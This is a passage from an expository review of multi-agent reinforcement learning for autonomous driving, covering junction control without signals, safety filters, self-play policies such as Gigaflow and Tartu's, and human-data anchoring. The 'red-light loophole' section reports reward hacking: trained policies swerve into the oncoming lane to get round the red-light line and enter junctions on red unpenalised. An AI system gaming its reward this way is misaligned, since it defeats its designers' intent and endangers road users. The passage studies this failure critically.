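
| Share of robot vehicles | Junction I | Junction II | Junction III | Junction IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15% | 42% | −41% | −16% |
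| 60% | 0% | 49% | −3% | 8% |
| 70% | 26% | 49% | 3% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% | 52% | 13% | 44% |
| 90% | 41% | 53% | 11% | 52% |
| 100% | 42% | 53% | 22% | 67% |

So the method needs most vehicles to be robots at three of the four junctions. Wang and colleagues also claim that 5% robot vehicles are enough to prevent congestion at Junction I with 700 vehicles an hour. But they count a junction as congested only when the average speed drops below one metre per second, which is slower than walking.

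A later study, *Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination* (Islam, Li and colleagues, 2024), added vans, trucks and semi-trailers at the same four junctions. With 10% robot vehicles, the average wait at Junction I was 122 seconds. The reported percentages imply waits of about 37 seconds with traffic lights and 128 seconds with neither lights nor robot vehicles, so 10% robot vehicles made almost no difference compared with leaving the junction uncontrolled. With 90% robot vehicles, the wait fell to 13 seconds. Part of that gain may come from the change in vehicle mix, because above 70% the robot cars replace trucks and vans as well as ordinary cars. The researchers also report that trucks gained most, with waits 87% shorter than at the lights. Trucks made up 0.3% of traffic at that share of robot vehicles, or roughly 33 trucks across all four junctions and all ten runs.

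Results for whole networks are less consistent. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 14 junctions and switched off the traffic lights at some of them. In the best case, with 80% robot vehicles and eight junctions without lights, the average wait fell from 6.17 to 5.09 seconds. With 50% robot vehicles, three of the five arrangements had longer waits than when every junction had lights, and the worst reached 7.92 seconds.

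A short average wait can also hide a side road where nobody moves. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, measured the longest unbroken period during which the average wait on any approach exceeded a minute. With Wang and colleagues' method and 90% robot vehicles, this period lasted 375 of the 500 seconds measured. Islam and Li cut it to 140 seconds by adding a penalty for uneven queues to the reward. With ordinary lights it lasted all 500 seconds, so the lights in this comparison were a weak baseline. Parks-Young and Sharon's figures for Utah suggest that signals that respond to traffic would be a stronger one.

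### When the lights go out

Wang and colleagues give power cuts as one of the main reasons for their work. In their blackout test, they switched off all the signals after five minutes. Traffic at Junction I gridlocked within 15 minutes with no robot vehicles, but kept moving when 50% of vehicles were robots. With that share of robot vehicles, the average wait stayed low at all four training junctions.

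The researchers also simulated robot vehicles dropping out, for example because of a software failure. At Junction II, traffic stayed stable even when the share of robot vehicles suddenly fell from 90% to 50%. At the other three junctions, waits grew over time for most of the robot vehicle shares tested, though more slowly than with no control. In a separate test of poor radio links, coordination got worse but did not collapse when up to 20% of messages failed at each step. At the 20% failure rate, only about half of the messages that needed three steps arrived (0.8³ = 0.51).

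These tests are useful, but they understate how disruptive a failure can be. When a robot vehicle drops out in the simulation, it behaves like an ordinary simulated driver and keeps going. Real ones can stop where they are, as Baidu's robotaxis did in Wuhan, and a car that stops inside a junction blocks the people it was meant to help.

### What prevents the collisions

A hand-written rule can override the learned policy's decision to enter the junction. It checks each Go decision and blocks it if another vehicle is already crossing on a conflicting path. If several robot vehicles on conflicting paths choose Go together, the rule admits the one with the highest score, an average of waiting time and queue length, and holds the rest. The simulator also has its own emergency braking. Wang and colleagues write that their policy "is not designed to handle physical collisions".

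They also trained the system without the rule, using three different learning algorithms, and all three failed. Waits were still long after 500 rounds of training, because conflicting vehicles jammed the junction and the policy never got useful experience. So the rule makes learning possible as well as keeping vehicles apart.

How often the rule overrides the policy gives some idea of what the policy has learned about safety. In Wang and colleagues' tests, about 6% of decisions conflicted when 60% of vehicles were robots, and under 3% when all were. Islam and Li instead measured the share of Go decisions that the rule overrode, and got much higher figures for the same method on their 18-junction network.

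| Share of robot vehicles | Wang and colleagues' method | Islam and Li's method |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 20.7% |
| 60% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| 70% | 17.4% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 15.3% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 2.9% |

Islam and Li's policy receives a warning score for each direction, based on how many vehicles are about to enter on conflicting paths, and loses reward for choosing Go when the score is high. This works well when 90% of vehicles are robots but hardly helps at 40% or 50%, which Islam and Li attribute to human drivers dominating the traffic. The caution the policy has learned works mostly among vehicles running the same policy. Even at the best rate, 2.9%, it still relies on the rule to override 29 of every thousand Go decisions.

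These vehicles therefore learned when to go, while a fixed rule made their choices safe enough to try. Any claim that they coordinate safely has to rest on the rule, not on what they learned. The rule depends on knowing where the other vehicles are and what the other robot vehicles have decided, and some of that information arrives by radio. Breaking ties also requires every robot vehicle to compute the score in the same way, and all the robot vehicles in these studies run one policy. If a car from another maker did not share its decisions, the others would face another unpredictable driver.

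The simulator does not rule out crashes either. Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counted the vehicles that collided on a similar 14-junction network. With 80% robot vehicles and lights at only two junctions, 0.6% of 7,897 vehicles collided, or about 47 in a 17-minute run. The rate was higher in the comparison case, which apparently had lights at every junction. It was 2.8% there, and 6.9% with 20% robot vehicles. Fan concludes that junctions run by robot vehicles are safer than signals. But no real city has lights at which one vehicle in fifteen crashes, so the figures reflect how simulated cars behave in heavy traffic more than how safe either system is.

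*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a learned controller at a junction without signals, with and without a safety filter, a fixed rule that overrides unsafe actions. Without the filter, the controller had collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter, there were no collisions. The filter became more intrusive as the number of vehicles increased, and with five vehicles it stepped in during 38 cases, at least 23 of them unnecessarily.

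A policy can learn from its filter, however. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes policies that crashed when they moved to a new map. Retraining them there without a filter led to an average of 0.96 to 2.29 collisions per kilometre, depending on the reward. The researchers then kept a filter running during retraining and penalised the policy whenever the filter had to correct it. Afterwards the filter changed 6.1% of the policy's actions, down from 13.7%, and the policy also drove safely with the filter off. Only this last test could support a claim of learned safety, and Wang and colleagues' system has not passed it.

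### Simulated drivers who wait their turn

The greatest weakness of the junction studies is their simulated drivers. Wang and colleagues found that without lights or robot vehicles, Junction I becomes congested at 200 vehicles an hour. That is one vehicle every 18 seconds, and real drivers at a four-way stop cope with far more. Unlike real drivers, the simulated ones cannot wave each other through or take turns. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), which uses Wang and colleagues' method as a comparison, notes that the driver model yields on its own, and a junction full of drivers who yield may well lock up. Comparison with such drivers makes robot vehicles look better, especially in a blackout.

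The same simulated people are too obedient when they are behind a robot vehicle. They stay in the queue even when the car in front has stopped at an empty junction for no visible reason. Wang and colleagues concede that when robot vehicles are rare, people could change lanes to get round them, and that this could cause congestion and deadlock. In Islam and Li's network, the average wait on one approach was above a minute for more than six minutes. Some real drivers would have pulled out long before then, into a junction where the robot vehicles' control was based on the assumption that they would wait.

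The simulations probably overestimate the time robot vehicles save, and they leave out some of the behaviour most likely to cause a crash. Wang and colleagues propose collecting data on how people respond to robot vehicles at real junctions, because existing recordings mostly show ordinary traffic.

### A field test that estimates what each driver wants

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* that the usual model of human drivers in effect forces them to go first come, first served. They instead base their simulated drivers on recordings from a junction in Shanghai, with the drivers sorted into aggressive, normal and conservative types.

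Their method uses a potential game, in which a single score for the whole group rises whenever one member changes its action to its own advantage. If a program finds the actions with the highest group score, no driver can do better by changing its action alone. Each driver's part of the score combines progress, comfort and safety. The researchers measure safety as the difference between the times at which two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross. A car 20 metres from that point travelling at 10 metres per second and another 30 metres away travelling at 6 metres per second would arrive three seconds apart.

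The program describes each driver with two weights, one for how much the driver cares about making progress and one for how much they care about avoiding conflict. It predicts what each driver will do, compares the prediction with what the driver does, and adjusts the weights. If it predicted that a driver would slow down but the driver keeps accelerating, it rates that driver as more aggressive and slows the automated cars. It also gives more importance to vehicles that affect the others more.

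The researchers simulated 100 trials at each percentage of automated cars, with about eight vehicles per trial. A trial succeeded if no vehicle crashed and all of them got through the junction within 40 seconds. With 37.5% automated cars, the method succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 79% when the researchers switched off both kinds of adjustment. Crashes occurred in 1% of its trials and in 5% to 23% of trials with six other methods. At 100% automation, none of the seven methods had any crashes, so testing only with automated cars that make decisions the same way would not have revealed these differences in safety.

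The simulation somewhat favours the new method because the simulated people decide by weighing up their interests in a game, as the method assumes people do.

The researchers then tested the system at a site called Tongji Small Town, with safety drivers on board. Each test involved five to twelve vehicles in settings such as junctions and roundabouts, but only two or three were real automated cars. Several of the others were virtual human-driven cars.

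For comparison, the first test used two automated cars running a commercial start-up's software and one car with an experienced human driver. All three accelerated for about eight seconds, braked abruptly when they got close, and stopped. The human driver left first. The automated cars did not move again until their safety drivers took over, at about 24 and 35 seconds.

With the potential game in control and three virtual cars added, all the vehicles got through the junction. One virtual driver ignored the plan and kept accelerating, so the program reclassified that driver as aggressive and made an automated car wait.

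This is better evidence than a simulation in which vehicles always follow the plan, because real cars had to carry it out. But Fang and colleagues describe single runs and give no collision rate for the field test. Besides the change in software, the human driver's car in the second run had a radio unit that displayed a recommended speed. The driver was free to ignore it and at first sped up, then saw several vehicles approaching fast and followed the recommendation. The driver in the first run had no such help, so some of the improvement may have come from telling a person what the other cars were about to do.

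## Driving policies trained only among copies of themselves

In most of the junction studies, a hand-written formula controls the simulated drivers and makes them more patient than real people. Large-scale self-play replaces these drivers with copies of the policy, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. The best-known example uses Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any recordings of human driving.

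### How Gigaflow trains a policy

Gigaflow simulates 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It represents a car as a rectangle with a position, a direction and a speed, and the road as a set of lanes and edges, without drawing images. This keeps the cost under $5 per million kilometres, and a full training run covers about 9,500 years of driving in less than ten days. The roads are stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight artificial maps. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, sometimes passing through a few waypoints.

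The policy receives its own vehicle's speed and steering angle, the shape of the road, nearby stop lines and traffic lights, and the position, direction, speed and size of up to 20 other road users. It does not receive their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds during training it picks one of 12 actions, each of which changes the vehicle's forward and sideways acceleration by a set amount. The main rewards are as follows:

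| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | −(c + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), with c between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | Between 0 and −3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | Between 0 and −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit on acceleration or jerk | Between 0 and −0.1 per step |

Smaller rewards encourage the vehicle to keep moving, stay near the middle of its lane and face the right way.

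At the start of each simulated drive, the program draws new variable amounts for each road user and gives the policy only those for its own vehicle. With c at 3, a driver loses 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second. With c at 0, it loses 1 point, which it regains at the next waypoint. One network therefore produces cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. Because the network cannot identify which kind is approaching, it has to learn to cope with all of them. The researchers also made up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

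This variety improves on the self-play of the lever game, where both players behave identically. But the drivers vary mainly in how they weigh the rewards, and none of the rewards listed in the paper's appendix concerns giving way to traffic on a main road, so reckless and cautious drivers alike have little reason to learn that rule.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long test, the trained policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, before it hit anything or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres.

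The two figures measure different things. Each simulated world in the test held 50 cars, all running the same policy with the same cautious settings. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, had the policy choose actions 15 times a second and padded the vehicle sizes it perceived by 10 centimetres on each side. The result shows that the policy coordinates extremely well with copies of itself. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence of a robust traffic simulator, but it does not show how safe the policy is in mixed traffic.

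The benchmark scores are more informative because other programs control the surrounding cars. On nuPlan, which uses traffic scenes recorded in four cities, the policy scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with a previous best of 92.2. On one set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it scored 99, while a hand-written expert scored 92 in the same set-up. On Waymax, which uses scenes from Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

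These results count against any claim that a self-play policy can drive only among its own copies, but they are weaker evidence about how it would drive among people. The paper describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers", but in the nuPlan and Waymax tests only the starting positions and some of the routes come from people. After that, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from the junction studies, set the other cars' speeds. These simulated drivers are patient, so a car that pulls out in front of one will often avoid a collision. The scenes also last only 8 to 14 seconds, and nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations.

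High scores on such tests may not depend on practising with copies. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained by controlling one car among recorded and formula-driven traffic with a version that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding cars. Their average scores across six tests were about equal, although the self-play version had trained for twice as many updates.

### Who gives way in Tartu

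*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tests more directly what self-play teaches. The team, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, wants to put a self-play policy into a real car. They followed Gigaflow's approach but trained on a detailed map of their city, with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their rewards are similar to Gigaflow's and vary from driver to driver in the same way.

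The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Give-way signs are much more common in the city, so the researchers treated every stop line as a give-way line, where a car has to stop only if another is coming. The policy could observe the lines but received no reward or penalty for what it did at them.

Researchers tested whether a driving policy trained only among copies of itself had learned that a car at a stop line should give way to traffic on the main road. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if both kept a constant speed. Copies of the policy drove both cars. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters, although the rule required the side-road car to do so every time. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated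 all 63 encounters, the outcome changed in only one.

So the policy had learned to avoid the other car without learning who has priority. With only 63 meetings, 59% could easily have arisen by chance if the true rate were half. Something else must decide who goes first, perhaps small differences in distance and speed, though the study does not identify it. This works well among copies because both cars run the same network on nearly the same information, and one slows when the other goes. Training does not correct the habit, because both cars reach their destinations without a crash and the reward is much the same whichever goes first.

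A person driving on the main road expects a car on the side road to wait. If the automated car pulls out in front of that person, as it did in 59% of the tests, the two avoid a collision only if one of them brakes in time. When the automated car is on the main road instead, it slows down while the person at the stop line waits, as the sign requires. Neither moves for a moment, and a driver behind the automated car may not expect it to brake.

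If the policy behaved this way with a driver who always obeys the sign, this would match the earlier two-convention example with q at 0.41, and both cars would go in about 30% of such encounters. The true figure should be lower, because the policy chooses a new action every tenth of a second, so it can still brake if the other car doesn't, and because its training included careless drivers.

Even so, the training records suggest how much the policy depends on the other vehicle's cooperation. Nearly half of all collisions (49%) involved a vehicle whose collision penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range, although fewer than a fifth of pairs would include such a vehicle. The other vehicle's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this is because avoiding a collision requires both vehicles to cooperate, and they list excessive reliance on other vehicles' cooperation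 among the likely causes of their policy's failures.

There are signs of this in CARLA, where hand-written programs drive the other cars. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations. In most, the policy had no one to give way to or stopped in the wrong place, but in 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Two of its 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it failed to give way at a four-way stop.

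*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out the principle that "right of way is given, not taken", so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction. One could therefore defend the main-road car's braking as courtesy when another car has already pulled out, but the principle does not support the side-road car pulling out and relying on the other to brake.

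Some road rules do emerge without a specific reward. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) reports that simulated drivers trained only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding developed seven familiar behaviours, including obeying traffic signals and keeping to lanes. Imperfect perception and crowded roads were two crucial causes. The Tartu policy likewise turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests, probably because being in the correct lane helps a driver whatever the others do, while claiming priority helps only if the others recognise it.

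A collision count cannot show whether a policy has learned a right-of-way rule, because cars can cross safely without following it. *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made this point about its own policy, which was supposed to learn to give priority to cars from the right. The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which all the cars arrived almost together, and counted an infraction whenever one crossed out of turn. Few later self-play studies report such a test.

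### Pedestrians at crosswalks

Sisask and colleagues also staged 64 encounters with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. The policy stopped in 39% of them. They repeated the encounters with the pedestrian already walking across:

| What the policy did | Share of encounters |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

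The researchers count the first two outcomes as yielding, for a total of 85%. This is generous, because driving behind a pedestrian is safe only if the pedestrian keeps walking, and a person who sees a car heading for the crosswalk may stop or step back into its path. The simulated pedestrians could not react this way because they followed fixed paths in both training and testing. This encouraged the policy to treat a pedestrian as an object whose movement it could predict exactly.

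The policy also receives no label distinguishing pedestrians from vehicles, because the perception system on the team's real car does not provide one. It has to infer the difference from size and speed. The study gives no figures for human drivers at the same crosswalks, so it does not show how much worse 39% is than local practice. Even so, the car is not ready for a city street if it drives across in front of 15% of the people already walking.

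### The red-light loophole

Driving policies can also learn bad habits from gaps in the reward. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points for touching the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars steered into that lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend.

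The manoeuvre brings a car into a junction on red and on the wrong side of the road, where a human driver would least expect it. The policy had a poor red-light record in CARLA, but the manoeuvre accounted for only about 16%, or about 18, of the 110 violations that the team checked by hand. The other 84% or so came from a difference in scoring, because CARLA also counts a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

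Gigaflow's training created a different incentive to run red lights, because reinforcement learning usually values later rewards less than immediate ones. In Gigaflow, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.97 if it arrives ten seconds later and about 0.82 if it arrives a minute later. If the penalty for running a light is 0.1, waiting ten seconds is better than running it, but waiting a minute is worse. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less. They report that the policy also waits at the longer lights in the benchmarks, even though running them might earn more reward.

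In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for automated driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

### Standstills with other programs' cars

The Tartu policies got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. In one typical case, the policy pulled out to pass the vehicle ahead despite an oncoming car. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. In other cases, the policy stopped halfway through a tight turn although it had room to finish.

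Gigaflow's much stronger policy also had some trouble of this kind. Gridlocks made up a third of its recorded infractions in CARLA, and the researchers blame CARLA's own traffic for them. They may be right, but on a real street the drivers waiting behind would be delayed just as long whichever program was at fault.

### Whether scale and better rewards would fix this

One could object that the Tartu policies are small and undertrained. The table compares Gigaflow's policy with the better-tested of the two Tartu policies, which uses a transformer network. The lower rows come from Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes.

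| | Gigaflow | Tartu transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable values in the network | About 6 million | 638,000 |
| Simulated driving experience | 9,500 years | 57 years |
| Training roads | Altered CARLA maps | Tartu |
| Driving score out of 100 | 92 | 23 |
| Collisions with vehicles per kilometre | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Red-light violations per kilometre | 0.04 | 2.82 |
| Stop-sign violations per kilometre | 0.03 | 0.64 |

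The two policies hit other vehicles about equally often, but the Tartu policy ran about 70 times as many red lights. If the loophole caused 16% of those violations, as in the hand-checked sample, it produced about 0.45 per kilometre, more than ten times Gigaflow's overall rate of red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues find this puzzling because, as far as they can tell, Gigaflow models red lights and their penalty in much the same way.

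Size may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect, because Gigaflow's policy also had over 160 times as much practice and trained on versions of the CARLA maps, which were not part of the Tartu policy's training. In the Tartu team's early experiments, larger networks made little difference. The Gigaflow paper is also unclear about what was rewarded at stop signs. Its main text mentions a penalty for running them, but its appendix describes one only for red lights.

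Unfamiliar roads cannot explain the results at stop lines and crosswalks, because the researchers ran those tests on the Tartu map. More training may not help there either, because it makes a policy better at earning its reward, and the reward does not depend on who has priority. Gigaflow's benchmarks do not record which of two cars went first, so its high scores do not show whether its policy learned the priority rule.

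*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) found that more self-play training brought proportional gains for policies that drive from images, but *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports diminishing returns. It also reports that in most of the remaining failures of a well-trained self-play policy, the policy keeps yielding or stays deadlocked until time runs out.

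Their remedy is to rewind the simulation to a point before the failure and let the same policy try again in a more cautious or more aggressive style. If a retry succeeds, and succeeds again with fresh random draws, the policy learns to imitate it. This took only 1% as much simulated experience as the original training and resolved many of the timeouts, which further self-play had not done. A retry qualifies only if it causes no new or earlier collision or road departure for any other vehicle. This safeguard is sensible, but it still allows retries that force another car to brake hard, and the other cars in this training are again copies of the policy that may yield to aggressive driving.

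Better rewards have produced clearer progress. TerraZero, a simulator from Applied Intuition, penalises running red lights and requires cars to slow almost to a halt at stop signs for a set time. It also mixes the learned drivers with hand-programmed ones, jaywalkers and crashed cars, partly so that the policy cannot rely on every other driver being a copy of itself. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report a nuPlan score of 94.19, just above Gigaflow's 93.8. On a harder test that includes construction zones and jaywalking, their policy scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system.

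TerraZero's policies also drove on the left in Singapore after training only on maps with right-hand traffic, about as well as a policy whose training had included Singapore. The map gives the direction of each lane, and the reward penalises driving against it, so the policy can follow a local convention that was absent from its training. The Tartu map also contained the stop lines, but the reward did not cover them, so the policy was not trained to use them.

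A program can easily check whether a car stopped, but scoring whether it gave way is harder, because a car can stop at a line and then pull out in front of someone. The program has to determine whether the other car had priority, whether it was close enough to matter and whether it had to slow down. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to do this.

A safety filter does not supply the missing rule either. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it trains with self-play and then screens each planned path with collision checks and other basic constraints. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but no cars collided in Tartu's 63 meetings, so a check for collisions alone would have found nothing to correct.

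Each new reward also needs tuning and can create a new loophole. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call this approach laborious and brittle, noting that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms. They propose using a small amount of recorded human driving to steer the policy away from habits that people do not share. Sisask and colleagues suggest the same for behaviour that is too hard to describe in a reward.

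## Driving policies trained with a small amount of human data

Recordings of human driving capture habits that are hard to describe in a reward. But a policy that learns only by imitating recordings needs a great many of them, and it tends to go wrong once a small error puts it in a situation the recorded drivers never faced. Cornelisse and colleagues propose training a policy almost entirely through self-play, using half an hour of recorded driving to keep it close to human habits.

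### How half an hour of driving steers self-play

The 30 minutes of recordings consist of 200 nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. From each scene, the researchers used only the path of the Waymo car that recorded it, which an expert human drove, because the recordings of the surrounding cars are less accurate.

The first stage fits a neural network to this driving. Given what the car could observe at one moment, the network assigns a probability to every movement the car could make in the next tenth of a second. Training raises the probability of the movement the human driver made. The researchers then keep this network fixed and call it the anchor.

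In the second stage, a new policy starts from scratch and learns by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. It controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in each scene. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with none of Gigaflow's finer terms. Training minimises this loss:

L = L_PPO + λ · E[ D_KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o) ) ]

- L_PPO is the ordinary reinforcement learning part, named after a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. It falls as the policy makes well-rewarded actions more likely.
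- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities π are from the anchor's probabilities τ when the car observes o. It is zero if they are identical.
- E takes the average over the situations that the policy itself gets into during self-play, so the anchor also influences it in situations that no recording contains.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used 0.075, and a value of 0 would give pure self-play.

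The divergence is the sum of τ × ln(τ/π) over all possible actions. Suppose that at some junction the anchor brakes with 80% probability and goes with 20%. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.19, while one that brakes only 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.19. So the penalty is small for a policy that balances the options differently from people, but large for one that almost never does what people usually do.

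The anchor policy, trained on 30 minutes of human data, got through only 37% of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road. The policy that self-play produced with the anchor's help got through 97%, so most of its skill comes from self-play.

### Ten thousand scenes with replayed traffic

The main test used 10,000 scenes held out from training. In one test, called human replay, the policy drove the Waymo car while everyone else followed their recorded paths. In another, copies of the policy controlled everyone. A collision counted as at-fault if the other road user was in front of the tested car and the tested car was moving towards it. The researchers compared their policies with a version of SMART, a model that imitates human driving, that was trained on the full dataset.

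| Policy | Human driving data | All collisions, among copies | All collisions, human replay | At-fault collisions, human replay | Left the road, human replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
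| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Counting all collisions, the pure self-play policy crashed nearly three times as often with replayed recordings of people as with copies of itself. Adding 30 minutes of human data to training lowered the at-fault collision rate in replay from 2.1% to 0.7%. More data made no clear difference to that rate, given margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The pure self-play policy's at-fault rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher in replay than among copies, while the gap for the policies anchored to human data was about 0.2 points.

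The anchored policies left the road about twice as often as pure self-play, which cancelled out the fall in collisions. With 30 minutes of human data, they reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.8% of replay scenes, compared with 96.7% for pure self-play. With ten minutes of data, total collisions rose to 3.9%, because collisions that did not count as the policy's fault went from 0.6% to 2.5%. This is probably because anchored policies drive more slowly, so replayed cars, which cannot brake, hit them from behind.

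The at-fault rule also misses some bad driving. If a car pulls out of a side road and another car hits its side, the collision does not count as the first car's fault because the other car was not in front of it. A policy that ignores priority, as the Tartu policy did at stop lines, is likely to cause this kind of crash. Total collisions are therefore also worth tracking, and they fell less, by a quarter, with 30 minutes of data.

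The 30-minute figure also understates how much real traffic data the method uses. Self-play used the maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. When the researchers cut this to ten scenes but kept the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate rose to 14%. The policy clearly needs this data, though maps and destinations are much cheaper to collect than good recordings of driving.

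More self-play is unlikely to replace the human data. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained plain self-play policies for 100 billion steps in the same simulator, PufferDrive. The policies had almost no at-fault collisions with each other. With cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve with training. It was highest with replayed recordings of human drivers. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap. Two of the researchers also worked on the anchored policies, so the studies are not fully independent.

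Distelzweig and colleagues got better results by letting a hand-written planner do most of the driving and using the learned policy only when the planner found no acceptable move. On 1,000 difficult scenes with replayed traffic, this combination scored 52 out of 100, compared with 37 for the learned policy alone and 21 for the planner alone. It scored 74 when self-play policies drove the other cars, so it did not close the gap between replayed and self-play traffic either.

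### Less severe collisions

Cornelisse and colleagues measured the severity of each at-fault collision by how much it changed the tested car's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. For two cars of equal mass, their formula gives a change of 0.55 times the closing speed. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above a change of 15 miles per hour, which two such cars would reach at a closing speed of about 27 miles per hour.

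Pure self-play had 213 at-fault collisions, and 23.3% of the changes in velocity were above that threshold. The anchored policy had 62, with 2.0% above it. Severe collisions therefore fell from at most 50 to about one. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the lower figure rests on a single event, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in velocity in the worst collision also fell, from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

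Speed probably explains much of this. Later rewards count for less, so a policy rewarded only at its destination earns more by arriving sooner. The pure self-play policy finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, while the anchored one took 6.4. In the researchers' videos, the anchored policy keeps longer gaps, cuts in less and yields more at junctions, while the self-play policy drives fast through narrow gaps.

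### An imitation model among its own copies

The imitation model had a higher total collision rate when it controlled every vehicle (6.1%) than when it drove among replayed human drivers (4.4%), the opposite of pure self-play. The 1.6% often quoted for it counts only at-fault collisions in replay, so it is not comparable with the 6.1%. A model that has learned to predict people can still fail among copies of itself, because small errors by several cars at once create situations that are missing from the recordings of human drivers. Such cars could therefore be safest when few of them are on the road.

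However, that comparison has a weakness, because the imitation model also left the road in 53.5% of cases when it controlled every road user, but in only 1.1% when it drove a single car. Something other than coordination between cars must be going wrong, perhaps in how the model moves pedestrians and cyclists, and the same fault may account for some of the collisions.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the training partners. The researchers trained some policies to drive one car among replayed recordings of human drivers instead of among copies of themselves. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replay scenes, a lower rate than any anchored policy, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes among their own copies. Policies trained with recordings of people therefore also do worse with unfamiliar partners.

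### What replayed people cannot test

The same experiment shows that a low collision rate in replay is not enough to call a policy compatible with people, because policies scored best when they had practised with traffic that never reacts.

Replay is too harsh in one respect, because the recorded cars cannot react to the tested car. *AETHER* (2026) compared replayed cars with cars that started from the same positions and followed the same routes but could react. Under replay, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into a tested car that had left its recorded path. Almost all of these were rear-end collisions. Across 656 pairs of runs, letting the cars react cut rear-end collisions from 195 to 9. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance. This supports counting at-fault collisions separately, despite the blind spot in the rule. *ReactSim-Bench*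 (2026) also found many collisions in replay once the tested car left its recorded path.

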